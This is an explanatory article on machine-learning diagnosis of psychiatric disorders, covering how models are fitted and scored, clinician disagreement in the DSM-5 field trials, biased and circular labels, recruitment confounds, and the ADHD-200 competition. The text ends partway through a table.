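# Machine-learning diagnosis of psychiatric disorders: how reliable it is and how to test it

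## What a diagnostic model does and how it is scored

Machine-learning diagnosis of psychiatric disorders uses statistical models fitted to data on past patients to predict which mental disorder, if any, a new person has. Researchers have built such models from brain scans, health records, questionnaires, recorded speech, phone data and interview transcripts. Many models score well in the study that produced them but much worse on patients from elsewhere, and a high score does not show that using the model helps anyone. Most models learn from diagnoses that clinicians have already made, so it helps to know how clinicians make them.

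### How psychiatrists diagnose now

A psychiatrist diagnoses mainly by talking to the patient. The interview covers the symptoms, the order in which they appeared, the family history and, where possible, what relatives or friends have noticed. The psychiatrist also carries out a mental state examination, observing the patient's current mood, attention, memory, language, perception and grasp of reality, and then compares the findings with written criteria in one of two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which lists nearly 300 conditions, according to Scientific American's *Psychiatrists plan to overhaul the mental health bible*. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), now in its eleventh edition. Hundreds of experts and thousands of clinicians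 worked on the ICD's psychiatric guide, according to *Clinical descriptions and diagnostic requirements for ICD-11 mental, behavioural and neurodevelopmental disorders* from PAHO, the WHO's office for the Americas.

A psychiatric diagnosis requires more than adding up symptoms. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Chapter 1. Use of the Manual* (2022), the DSM is meant to assist trained clinicians, who must also weigh the social, psychological and biological factors that may have contributed to the disorder. Many people have some traits of autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for instance, and a diagnosis depends on how severe and persistent the traits are and how much they disrupt the person's life. A model given only a list of symptoms therefore has less information than the clinician it imitates.

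Doctors order blood tests, urine tests and scans to rule out physical causes, as the review *Validated metabolomic biomarkers in psychiatric disorders* explains, but laboratory tests play almost no part in confirming a psychiatric diagnosis. Doctors can still miss a physical illness. In *Psychiatrists’ Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window Into Mental Health*, KFF Health News described a woman with depression who tried four antidepressants and two antipsychotics over two years before her primary care doctor noticed an autoimmune marker in her blood. A specialist diagnosed lupus, and her depression lifted soon after she began taking a steroid, though she cannot be certain that inflammation had caused it.

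In Nautilus' *I’m Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026), a member of the committee planning the next DSM explains why psychiatry lacks biological tests. Apart from certain proteins in Alzheimer's disease, no psychiatric condition has a scientifically valid biomarker, a measurable biological sign of the disease. The biological changes are subtle, and the disorders are syndromes, clusters of symptoms that overlap. Many patients meet the criteria for both an anxiety disorder and a mood disorder, and conditions such as major depression probably contain several subgroups that arise in different ways. The committee still wants to make room for biology, and the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) includes biomarkers as one of four parts of a future assessment, although the APA does not consider them ready for widespread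 use.

### Why machine learning looked attractive

*Traditional masculinity ideologies are associated with psychiatric diagnoses in men*, a study that used a full structured interview, estimates that one typically takes around 90 minutes, as the interviewer works through set questions for each DSM disorder. Few people can conduct one. WHO's *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions* (2025) put the global median at 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. Governments spend up to $65 per person on mental health in high-income countries and as little as $0.04 in low-income countries.

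Even in England, a rich country, the shortage has led to long waiting lists. The number of children and young people waiting for an ADHD assessment rose from about 21,000 in April 2019 to about 270,000 in December 2025, according to the interim report of the Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026). In some areas the wait has reached 10 to 15 years (NHS England, *Plain English summary of the ADHD Taskforce report*). For autism, there were 294,792 open referrals in June 2026, around nine in ten of them past the recommended 13 weeks (National Autistic Society, *Autism assessment waiting times*, 2026).

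Clinicians also disagree. According to the review *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning*, their agreement on major depression and generalised anxiety fell into the "questionable" and "unacceptable" ranges in trials of the current DSM. A fitted model costs little to run, can be used where there is no psychiatrist, and, in its conventional forms, always gives the same answer for the same data.

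It is less clear how much faster diagnosis would help. The final report of the English review, published in October 2026, argued that diagnosis has become the main way to get support that people could and should receive earlier, and called for help based on need before, during and after assessment. A tool that shortened the queue for assessment would not by itself add therapists or prescribers.

### From past patients to a yes or no

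Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 past patients and wants a model that detects depression. Researchers first choose the inputs, called features, such as age, hours of sleep and the answers to twenty questions. They then label each patient "depressed" or "not depressed", based on a clinician's diagnosis or a research interview. Finally, they set aside the records of 200 patients for testing.

The other 800 patients are used to fit the model, which means adjusting numbers in it called parameters. A computer program starts with rough values, calculates an output for each patient, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and changes the parameters to reduce the difference. It repeats these steps until the difference stops shrinking or the researchers stop it. Simple models can be fitted with a formula or a few repetitions, but large models need many repetitions.

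The fitted model turns a new person's inputs into a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the person looks more like the patients with the label. To get a yes or no, somebody has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags a person who scores 0.62 but not one who scores 0.41. Moving the cut-off changes who gets flagged but not the model.

Testing the model on the 200 held-back patients shows whether it has learned anything that applies to new people. A model can overfit, which means it fits chance patterns in its 800 training patients as well as real ones. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (Cao, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical sign as high accuracy on the training data and close to 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss, on the held-back data.

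### Three kinds of model

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, a penalised regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The sum is z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ, where the x's are the inputs and the b's the weights, and the score is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Ordinary regression picks the weights that best fit the training patients, so it tends to overfit when there are many inputs and few patients. The LASSO, a type of penalised regression, minimises the error plus λ(|b₁| + … + |bₖ|), so it keeps an input only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty on its weight. Many weights become exactly zero. The researchers use the training data to choose λ, which sets the size of the penalty. Anyone can read the remaining weights, but Cao and colleagues caution against treating them as odds ratios or other statistical evidence about a risk factor.

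A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a non-linear function to it. This lets the network represent combinations that a single sum misses, such as short sleep that matters only in people who also report low mood. Networks can work on raw scans or sound without anyone listing the useful inputs in advance, but they are hard to interpret because no single weight has a plain meaning.

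A language model is a large neural network trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It can offer a diagnosis without the steps above. A researcher pastes in an interview transcript and asks which disorder fits, and the model answers in words. Some researchers train it further on labelled patients, but this is optional. The answer comes without a score or a cut-off, so a researcher who wants a score must ask the model for a rating or calculate one from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Changing the wording of the request can change who receives the diagnosis, much as moving a cut-off would.

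### Diagnosis, onset and response to treatment

A diagnostic model estimates whether a person has a disorder now, and its inputs and labels come from about the same time. A model of onset uses inputs from people who do not yet have the disorder and labels from months or years later. Researchers have built onset models for depression and anxiety with data from the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging, which follows middle-aged and older adults. A model of treatment response uses inputs from people who already have the diagnosis and labels that record whether they improved on a particular drug or therapy.

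Success at one of these tasks implies little about the others. C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation measured by a blood test, is raised in about a quarter of patients with depression. KFF Health News describes research in which those patients seemed to do better on drugs that alter dopamine than on the most common antidepressants alone. The protein would be a poor diagnostic test for depression because it would miss about three quarters of patients, but it might still help a doctor choose a drug if larger studies confirm the finding. Choosing a drug also takes more than one model, because a model that forecasts response to a single drug cannot show that another would have worked worse. Cao and colleagues therefore object to calling such a model "precision medicine".

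Published work often calls all of this "prediction", and sometimes uses the word for studies that do none of it. Cao and colleagues collected reviews of studies that used the word. In diabetes research, 61% of those studies reported only an association, meaning a statistical link between a measurement and a disease in one set of data, and did not try to apply it to new people. In sports science, the share was 65% for studies of injury and 90% for studies of talent.

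They propose reserving "prediction" for results on people the model has not seen, and using "prospective prediction" when the outcome occurs after the inputs were collected. They also distinguish when the outcome occurs from when the model is tested. A model tested on patients who arrive next year may still only detect present depression, and a model that forecasts depression two years ahead may have been tested only on held-back members of the original group. When a paper claims that a model "predicts depression", readers can usually tell whether it detects or forecasts depression by checking when the researchers recorded the label relative to the inputs.

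### The jobs a tool might do

Even a model that really does diagnose can enter a clinic in several ways. From the least autonomous to the most, the main ones are:

- Screening: the tool checks a large group, most of whom are well, and picks out people for a full assessment.
- Triage: the tool sorts people who have already sought help, by urgency or by the clinic that suits them.
- Telling similar disorders apart: a clinician knows that the patient is ill, and the tool helps to distinguish, say, schizophrenia from bipolar disorder with psychosis.
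- Second opinion: the clinician reaches a diagnosis, and the tool supplies its own for comparison.
- Diagnosis without a clinician: the tool's answer becomes the diagnosis.

The jobs are listed by how much of the final diagnosis rests on the tool, which is a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. Someone whom a screening tool wrongly clears may never see a clinician, whereas a wrong second opinion goes to a psychiatrist who has already examined the patient and can reject it. A false diagnosis can also lead to the wrong treatment and hide the real cause of a person's difficulties, a risk that the English review's final report raises about diagnosis in general. *A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* (2026) argues for systems that work with people and adapt to their feedback, which would rule out the last job on the list.

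The jobs also require different test patients. A screening tool has to separate depressed people from everyone else in a general practice. A tool for telling disorders apart is never used on healthy people, so a study comparing patients with healthy volunteers would provide almost no evidence of how well it works.

### The basic measures of accuracy

Researchers score a model by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the procedure whose diagnosis they treat as correct, such as a structured interview or an expert panel's verdict. For example, a model might correctly classify 80 of 100 people who have a disorder by that standard and 80 of 100 who do not.

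| | 100 with the disorder | 100 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 80 | 20 |
| Model clears | 20 | 80 |

Suppose a model is tested on 100 people with a disorder and 100 without it, and classifies 80 in each group correctly. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the disorder whom it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disorder whom it clears, is also 80%. The 20 people with the disorder whom it cleared are false negatives, and the 20 people without it whom it flagged are false positives. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the sizes of the two groups, but the share of flagged people who have the disorder does, and it drops when the disorder is rare.

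Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 80%. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is also 80% in this table, but only because the groups are equal in size. Among 100 people with a disorder and 900 without, a model that classified everyone as not having the disorder would be right 90% of the time. Its sensitivity would be 0%, its specificity 100% and its balanced accuracy 50%, the same as random guessing.

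All these figures are for one cut-off. With a stricter one, the same model might flag only 60 of the people with the disorder and 5 of those without, for a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. With a looser one, it might flag 95 of those with the disorder and 50 of those without, for a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%. A screening programme that follows every flag with an interview might accept the looser cut-off, but a service that acts on the flag alone would want the stricter one.

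The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes a model's performance across all cut-offs. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) as the cut-off changes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disorder scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

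Readers can check the AUC by hand from the table, which contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person. If the model gave only a flag and no finer score, the ill person would rank higher in 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs and lower in 20 × 20 = 400, and the other 3,200 would be ties. Counting each tie as half gives 6,400 + 1,600 = 8,000 of 10,000, an AUC of 0.80. The two extra cut-offs break many of the ties, and the same count then gives 0.87 for the same model. Because an AUC of 0.87 and a balanced accuracy of 80% can describe the same tool, it is a mistake to compare one study's AUC with another's balanced accuracy.

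A "highly significant" difference between patients and healthy people may be useless for diagnosis. Significance concerns the averages of two groups, and as Cao and colleagues stress, it grows with the number of people in the study even when the groups overlap almost completely. Suppose a brain measurement follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. A study with 5,000 people in each group would almost certainly detect that difference, but the measurement's AUC would be about 0.56.

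## Choosing the diagnosis the model learns

The clinicians who supply a model's labels often disagree about the same patient, which makes the training examples inconsistent. Their disagreement also makes the final score hard to interpret, because when the model and the label differ, the label may be wrong.

### How often clinicians agree

The American Psychiatric Association measured this disagreement in the field trials for the DSM-5, the current manual, at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) describes the design, which stayed close to ordinary practice. The 279 clinicians had about as much training in the new criteria as any clinician could get after publication. They enrolled 2,246 patients, over 86% of whom had two diagnostic interviews, four hours to two weeks apart. The organisers chose that gap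 so that the two diagnoses would be independent but few patients would recover or fall ill in between. They also sampled extra patients with rare disorders, because a plain random sample would have needed about 560 people at a single site to give a precise estimate for a disorder affecting 5% of patients.

In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), each patient saw two clinicians who did not know the earlier diagnoses. Each clinician interviewed the patient as they normally would, then filled in a computerised checklist of diagnostic criteria. The paper reports the agreement between the two clinicians as kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

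| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |

The organisers rated a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79 "very good", 0.40 to 0.59 "good", 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable" and anything lower "unacceptable". Of the 23 diagnoses with precise enough estimates, 14 were good or very good. The estimate for generalised anxiety is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.36. For some other disorders, kappa varied a great deal by hospital. For bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, so labels made with the same manual can be much more reliable at one hospital than at another.

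Critics objected to calling a kappa of 0.4 "good". The researchers who tested the DSM-III around 1980 had set the threshold for good agreement at 0.7, and they reached 0.66 overall when different clinicians repeated the interviews. The DSM-5 organisers replied that the older trials had too few patients for most disorders and gave no confidence intervals. The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, whose trials used selected patients, trained research interviewers and, often, two raters watching the same videotape. So much of the drop in agreement on depression probably comes from using ordinary interviews and ordinary patients. Labels in hospital records also come from ordinary interviews with ordinary patients, so the DSM-5 figures are the better guide to how reliable those labels are.

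### The ceiling on a model's score

Kappa puts a rough limit on how accurate a model can appear. Suppose half the patients in a study have depression, and two clinicians each give the right answer with probability q, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability q² + (1 − q)². Each of them diagnoses depression in half the patients, so chance alone would make them agree half the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

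κ = (q² + (1 − q)² − ½) / ½ = (2q − 1)²

For a kappa of 0.28, 2q − 1 is about 0.53 and q is about 0.76. A model that was never wrong about who is depressed would match one clinician's labels for about 76% of patients. A model that was right for 85% of patients would match them for about 69%. The same formula gives a ceiling of about 72% for generalised anxiety, 84% for schizophrenia, 91% for PTSD and 92% for autism.

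The ceiling changes when the disorder is rarer. If one patient in ten is depressed, a kappa of 0.28 implies that each clinician is right about 86% of the time. Among 1,000 patients, a clinician would then diagnose depression in 86 of the 100 depressed people and in 126 of the other 900. A perfect model would flag only 86 of the 212 people diagnosed, so its sensitivity measured against the clinician's labels would be 41%.

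These calculations assume that clinicians make mistakes independently. But clinicians who learned the same manual and hear the same incomplete story from a patient tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes raise kappa without making anyone more accurate, so the real q would be lower than the formula suggests. Patients may also tell a second interviewer things they did not tell the first. Kappa then partly reflects changes in the patient's account, which makes the clinicians look worse than they are.

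A model can even score above the ceiling if the same doctors labelled both the training and the test patients. It can then learn their habits, such as readily diagnosing depression in anyone who sleeps badly, and be marked correct for repeating their mistakes. Ninety per cent accuracy against one clinician's diagnoses of depression would therefore be a reason to suspect that the model had learned that clinician's habits.

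Random labeling mistakes do less harm in the training data than in the test data. If clinicians mislabel 24% of patients at random, the correct label is still the most common one in any large group of similar patients. With enough data, a model can learn the correct answer and become more accurate than the clinicians who supplied the labels. Researchers who test the model against labels with the same error rate would not see this improvement.

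### Different patients under one name

Even a label that every clinician agreed on could cover very different patients. The DSM requires at least five of nine symptoms for major depression, including low mood or loss of interest, and 227 combinations of symptoms meet that rule. Two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Patients vary even more than the 227 combinations suggest, because the manual counts opposites, such as sleeping too little and sleeping too much, as one symptom.

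PTSD is far more varied. After a traumatic event, a diagnosis requires at least one of five symptoms of reliving it, one of two kinds of avoidance, two of seven changes in thinking and mood, and two of six signs of heightened arousal. Those rules allow 31 × 3 × 120 × 57 = 636,120 combinations of symptoms, and two people can qualify without sharing any.

PTSD nonetheless had one of the highest kappas in the field trials. Clinicians can agree about who meets a definition even when it doesn't pick out one illness, just as they can agree about who has a fever. Such a category may have no single brain signature for a model to find. In an article for Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), the psychiatrist Aftab describes brain-scan research that found reduced activity in regions for cognitive control in about 25% of patients with depression. These patients respond poorly to the most common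 antidepressants. A model trained on the single label "depression" would group them with the other 75%.

Most patients also have more than one disorder. At the Houston site of the field trials, only a minority of people with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety had just one of the four. One or both clinicians diagnosed PTSD in 37 of 39 patients sampled for mild brain injury, compared with 34 of 43 sampled for PTSD itself. This overlap helps to explain the low kappas. If one clinician records all four disorders and the other attributes every symptom to PTSD, they disagree on three of the four diagnoses.

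A yes-or-no label for depression reflects these choices. The "not depressed" group will include people whose sleeplessness and low mood a clinician attributed to PTSD, and the model has to learn to separate them from depressed people with the same complaints. Researchers can avoid this problem by excluding anyone with a second disorder, but the model then learns from patients whom clinics rarely see.

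### Circular labels and billing codes

Some labels are too easy to predict because they are calculated from the model's inputs. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine items scored from 0 to 3, and many studies label anyone with a total of 10 or more as depressed. If researchers train a model to predict that label from the nine answers, it only has to learn to add them and compare the total with 10. Its AUC will be close to 1, but it will have learned nothing about depression beyond what the questionnaire already measures.

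Circular labels can be harder to spot. If a model predicts PHQ-9 scores and its inputs include a separate sleep questionnaire, those inputs contain part of the label, because the PHQ-9 has its own sleep item. A language model given the transcript of a diagnostic interview has the patient's answers to the questions that produced the diagnosis. It may still be useful for scoring interviews, but its accuracy is weak evidence of how it would do on an ordinary conversation. Researchers can avoid circularity by having someone who has not seen the model's inputs make the diagnosis. Predicting a questionnaire's total score from three of its items is also legitimate if the researchers present the result as a shorter questionnaire.

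Health records provide labels for far more patients than interview studies could reach. These labels are usually diagnostic codes that clinicians enter so that an insurer or health service will pay for a visit. A doctor may enter a code for depression while still ruling it out, choose a vague code to spare the patient a stigmatising one, or choose a code that the insurer covers. Some researchers require two codes on separate dates, which removes many provisional diagnoses but also excludes people who came only once.

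Missing codes are harder to fix, because someone who has never sought help has no code. Suppose 100 people in a set of records have depression, but doctors have coded only 50 of them. A model that finds all 100 and flags nobody else would appear to have 50 false positives. Researchers might then adjust it to stop flagging the undiagnosed people, who have the most to gain from a screening tool.

### Race and schizophrenia

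Clinicians can also make systematic mistakes about particular groups. In the United States, they diagnose schizophrenia much more often in Black patients than in white patients. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis in the United States* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) estimated the odds to be about 2.4 times as high. The gap remained in studies that used structured interviews.

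Part of the racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnoses could reflect real differences in exposure to poverty, discrimination and other risks, but there is also evidence of misdiagnosis. Gara, Minsky and colleagues (*A Naturalistic Study of Racial Disparities in Diagnoses at an Outpatient Behavioral Health Clinic*, 2019) found that among patients already diagnosed with schizophrenia, Black patients screened positive for major depression more often than white patients. Clinicians may have given less weight to the Black patients' mood symptoms. Severe depression can cause hallucinations and delusions, and it is treated differently from schizophrenia.

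Suppose 100 Black and 100 white patients all have depression with psychosis, and clinicians wrongly record schizophrenia for 30 of the Black patients and 10 of the white ones. A model trained on these records learns to rate schizophrenia as more likely in Black patients than in white patients with the same symptoms. Deleting the race column helps little, because postcode, hospital and way of speaking are all correlated with race. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same error and repeating it counts as correct. The model could even look equally accurate in both groups.

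Random mistakes in the diagnoses cancel out over many patients, but mistakes that lean one way do not, so collecting more data of the same kind makes the model more confident in the error. Researchers need diagnoses from another source for at least some patients, such as experts who read interview transcripts without knowing the patient's race.

### Better labels and what they cost

Researchers most often improve on routine diagnoses by using a structured interview. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* summarises research on the SCID, the standard interview for DSM disorders, and reports kappas of roughly 0.56 to 0.78 when patients are interviewed twice. In Iranian studies, the kappa for anxiety disorders was only 0.34. The main burden is time. At about 90 minutes each, 1,000 interviews would take 1,500 hours, not counting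 second interviews to check agreement. The SCID also follows the DSM's definitions, so it makes the labels more consistent but doesn't make the categories more valid.

Several clinicians can diagnose each patient and take a majority vote. If each is right 76% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a panel of three will be right about 85% of the time and a panel of five about 91%. The improvement is smaller when all the panel members work from one recording or case file, because they all lack whatever information it leaves out. Trials of autism devices have relied on specialists' diagnoses in a similar way. Panels are expensive, so researchers sometimes reserve them for the test patients and train on cheaper labels. This is sensible because random mistakes do more harm in testing than in training.

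Following patients over time can also help. Van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, mentions checking each diagnosis at a three-month follow-up and keeping only those that have not changed. Three months would miss many cases of bipolar disorder first diagnosed as depression, since the first episode of mania may come years after the first depression. Longer follow-up could catch more of them, but some patients drop out over several years. Later clinicians may also copy the diagnosis already in the file, which makes it look more stable than it is.

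Researchers can also drop the yes-or-no label and predict how severe each symptom is. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP), a classification built by a consortium of researchers, treats disorders as extremes of ordinary variation and groups symptoms that tend to occur together. Predicting severity keeps information that a cut-off discards and avoids relying on poorly justified thresholds. Aftab recalls that Robert Spitzer, who led work on the DSM-III, explained the choice of five symptoms for depression by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". But a severity score still comes from the patient's answers or a clinician's rating, and someone has to decide how high it must be before treatment starts.

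Normative modelling does without diagnoses during training. Researchers measure something, such as the thickness of part of the brain's outer layer, in thousands of people from the general population. They then fit a model of the expected value and the normal spread at each age, usually separately for each sex, much like a growth chart for children. A new person's result becomes a distance from the expected value:

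z = (measured value − expected value) / normal spread

If the expected thickness for a 30-year-old woman is 2.7 mm and the spread is 0.1 mm, a measurement of 2.45 mm gives a z of −2.5. Fewer than 1 in 100 women her age would have a lower value.

Normative modeling shows how much patients with the same diagnosis differ from each other. Wolfers and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping the Heterogeneous Phenotype of Schizophrenia and Bipolar Disorder Using Normative Models*, found that extreme deviations were common in both disorders, but only a few places in the brain had them in more than 2% of patients. The average difference between patients and healthy people therefore described few individual patients.

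People with unusual brain measurements are not necessarily ill. With 1,000 measurements per scan, a healthy person would have about 46 more than two standard deviations from the expected value by chance alone. Differences between scanners can look like differences between people, and researchers have to decide whom to include in the reference group. Most importantly, the result is a distance from the expected value, not a diagnosis, so researchers still need information about symptoms or later outcomes to find out which deviations matter.

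### Should models learn DSM categories at all?

Van Oosterzee thinks better labelling would not solve the main problem, which is that models learn DSM categories at all. She argues that the categories describe symptoms without identifying causes, and are little help in predicting how a patient will fare or which treatment will work. A model trained to reproduce them is an "expert mimicry" system, which at best gives the patient the diagnosis a psychiatrist would have given, with the same weaknesses. She also doubts that faster diagnosis would help patients much, since current methods are already fairly cheap.

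She argues that researchers who hope a model will find the biology the manual left out would have trouble recognising its success. If a brain-scan model did find a real disease process, some patients with the DSM label would lack that process and some people without the label would have it, because the DSM groups together people with different conditions. The model's diagnoses would differ from the psychiatrists', so it would get a low score. To see that it had succeeded, researchers would need a second set of labels based on the disease process, which is unknown for nearly all psychiatric disorders. Alzheimer's disease is the exception, and since 2025 doctors in the United States have had an approved blood test for its proteins to help confirm the diagnosis, according to Nautilus.

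Van Oosterzee's strongest point is that a high score against DSM labels doesn't validate the labels. She goes too far in claiming that a model can never improve on the clinicians who trained it. A model can average out their random mistakes, and the field trials suggest that clinicians make many when diagnosing depression. She calls the reliability of DSM diagnoses "generally acceptable", which is hard to reconcile with a kappa of 0.28 for depression. However, averaging doesn't change the DSM categories, so it addresses the problem of inconsistent doctors but not her complaint about the manual.

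The main reply is practical. The committee planning the next DSM defends categories because clinicians have to choose among limited options, such as whether to prescribe a drug or admit someone to hospital. Insurers, health services and schools also use diagnoses to decide who gets help. A child who has waited years for an autism assessment needs a diagnosis that the local service recognises, even if future science would describe the child differently. Van Oosterzee herself accepts in footnotes that such a model could help where trained professionals are scarce, and that a second opinion from one could make diagnoses more reliable and expose bias.

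She would rather have models predict outcomes that researchers can later check, such as a suicide attempt or the response to a particular antidepressant. *Prognostic Biomarkers and Precision Psychiatry*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that biological markers are currently more useful for forecasting the course of illness and sorting patients by risk than for diagnosis. Outcomes are also imperfect labels, because suicide attempts are rare and often go unrecorded, and a patient who improves on a drug might have improved without it.

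The label should depend on the decision the tool will inform. For a tool that prioritises people waiting for an autism assessment, the specialist's eventual diagnosis is a reasonable label. A diagnosis is useless as a label for a tool that helps choose a drug for people already known to be depressed, because they all have the same one.

### The next DSM

The diagnostic categories may soon change. In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the future of the DSM and proposed renaming it the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. By May the association's newspaper, Psychiatric News, was reporting the new name as decided (*Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress*, 2026). The association plans an online manual that it can update continually, but in January it had no strict timetable (WBHM, *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*).

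Under the proposal, a clinician would record four kinds of information: the patient's circumstances and daily functioning, any biological findings, the diagnosis, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur in many disorders. The diagnosis could start broad, such as "psychosis", and become more specific as the clinician learns more. The broad diagnosis could be useful to people who build models, because two clinicians who disagree over whether a patient has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder may well agree that the patient is psychotic. The committee would still have to show this in new field trials.

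The biological part would start almost empty. One candidate Aftab lists is a set of three "biotypes" of psychosis, which researchers derived from brain recordings, scans, eye tracking and cognitive tests. The biotypes cut across schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. People with one of them may respond better to the drug clozapine, but researchers have yet to confirm this. Another candidate is a genetic score for schizophrenia. People in the top 10% have 2.3 times the odds of the diagnosis, which is far too small a difference to diagnose anyone. *Transdiagnostic Biomarkers of Psychopathology*, an October 2026 review, suggests that biological measures may work better for features that several disorders share than for individual diagnoses, which would suit the proposed fourth part.

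An article published in Psychiatric Times in July (2026) argues that the committee largely overlooked whether the diagnoses are valid, and that if they are not, biomarkers, treatments and research would rest on an uncertain foundation. *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?* (Veldmeijer and van Os, 2026) discusses how a diagnosis affects the way people see themselves, drawing partly on one author's experience as a patient. The same concern applies to a model's labels, perhaps more so if a patient believes that a scan has proved the diagnosis.

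If a manual changed continually, model builders would also have to keep retraining their models, because a model continues to apply the criteria it was trained on. Old records may lack the information needed to relabel past patients, and then the builders would have to recruit new patients.

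## Recruiting patients and finding shortcuts in the data

Even with a sensible label, a model can learn the wrong thing if people with the label differ from people without it in some way unrelated to the disorder. Whether they do depends mostly on how researchers recruit them.

### Clear patients and healthy volunteers

Most diagnostic studies use a case-control sample, in which the patients come from a clinic and the healthy people are recruited elsewhere, for example through advertisements. This is cheap and a reasonable first experiment, because a model that cannot separate patients with a firm diagnosis from healthy volunteers will not manage anything harder. But clinicians don't need help telling these two groups apart. Nearly everyone who comes to a psychiatric clinic is distressed, and the clinician has to work out which disorder, if any, is causing the distress.

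Researchers often make the groups tidier still by leaving out mild cases, people with two disorders and anyone whose diagnosis is in doubt. Each exclusion tends to raise the score. Suppose a model for depression gives these answers:

| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Severe depression | 50 | 45 |
| Mild depression | 50 | 25 |
| Healthy volunteers | 50 | 47 |
| Another disorder, no depression | 50 | 30 |

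A study that recruited only severely depressed patients and healthy volunteers would report a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy of 92%. With all four groups, the balanced accuracy is 73.5%. In a clinic that sees no healthy volunteers, the sensitivity is 70%, the specificity 60% and the balanced accuracy 65%. The model is the same in all three cases, but its sensitivity and specificity change because they depend on who is tested.

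Comparing patients with unrelated healthy people can also make a test look more accurate than it would be in family screening. The Transmitter's *Quest for autism biomarkers faces steep statistical challenges* gives the example of a hypothetical genetic test for autism. Siblings of autistic people may carry many of the same variants, so a test that reliably distinguishes autistic people from unrelated people could be much less accurate in the families most likely to ask for it.

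### How a difference between groups becomes a false signal

Fitting adjusts a model to reduce its error, so the model will use a confound as readily as a symptom. One of several confounds in brain scans is the scanner, because different makers and settings give different values for the same brain. If a psychiatric hospital scans most of the patients and a university scans most of the volunteers, a model can score well by detecting which scanner was used.

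Movement during a functional MRI (fMRI) scan, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, creates false correlations between brain regions. Children and people with psychiatric disorders move more than healthy adults, so a model may really be detecting movement. Fidgeting is a real sign of ADHD, but a clinician can see it without a scanner. Researchers can discard the spoiled scans, but they then lose the most restless patients.

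Medication also separates patients from volunteers. A model that detects the effects of a drug is no use for a new patient who has never taken it. Studies of ADHD often stop stimulants for a day or two before the scan, which removes their immediate effects but not any changes from years of treatment. Age and sex also affect brain measurements. Clinics diagnose ADHD far more often in boys, so if half the volunteers are girls, a model can improve its accuracy by estimating a child's sex.

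Recordings and photographs have their own confounds. A microphone picks up the echo of a room, and a photograph depends on the camera and the lighting. If patients and volunteers visit different rooms, a model can use these differences to predict the diagnosis. It can also use the interviewer's questions, because interviewers ask different follow-up questions when they suspect that someone is ill.

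### The ADHD-200 competition

In 2011, researchers who had already scanned children and adolescents at eight centres pooled their data and held an open competition to diagnose ADHD. *The ADHD-200 Consortium* (2012) describes the rules. Teams received 776 sets of scans with diagnoses, together with each participant's age, sex, handedness and, in most cases, IQ. Four months later they received 197 more sets without diagnoses and had to classify each participant as healthy or as having either inattentive ADHD or combined ADHD, which adds hyperactivity. A correct answer earned one point, and correctly identifying ADHD but choosing the wrong type earned half a point. Fifty teams said they would compete, and 21 submitted answers.

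A team at the University of Alberta tried dozens of models on the fMRI scans, but none did better than a simple regression that used no scans, only the centre that collected the data, age, sex, handedness and three IQ scores (Brown, Sidhu and colleagues, 2012, *ADHD-200 Global Competition*). The team submitted the regression and got the highest score of any entry. The organisers described this as inconsistent with the intended rules and named the best imaging team, from Johns Hopkins University, as the winner.

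| Entry | Accuracy on the new participants |
|---|---|
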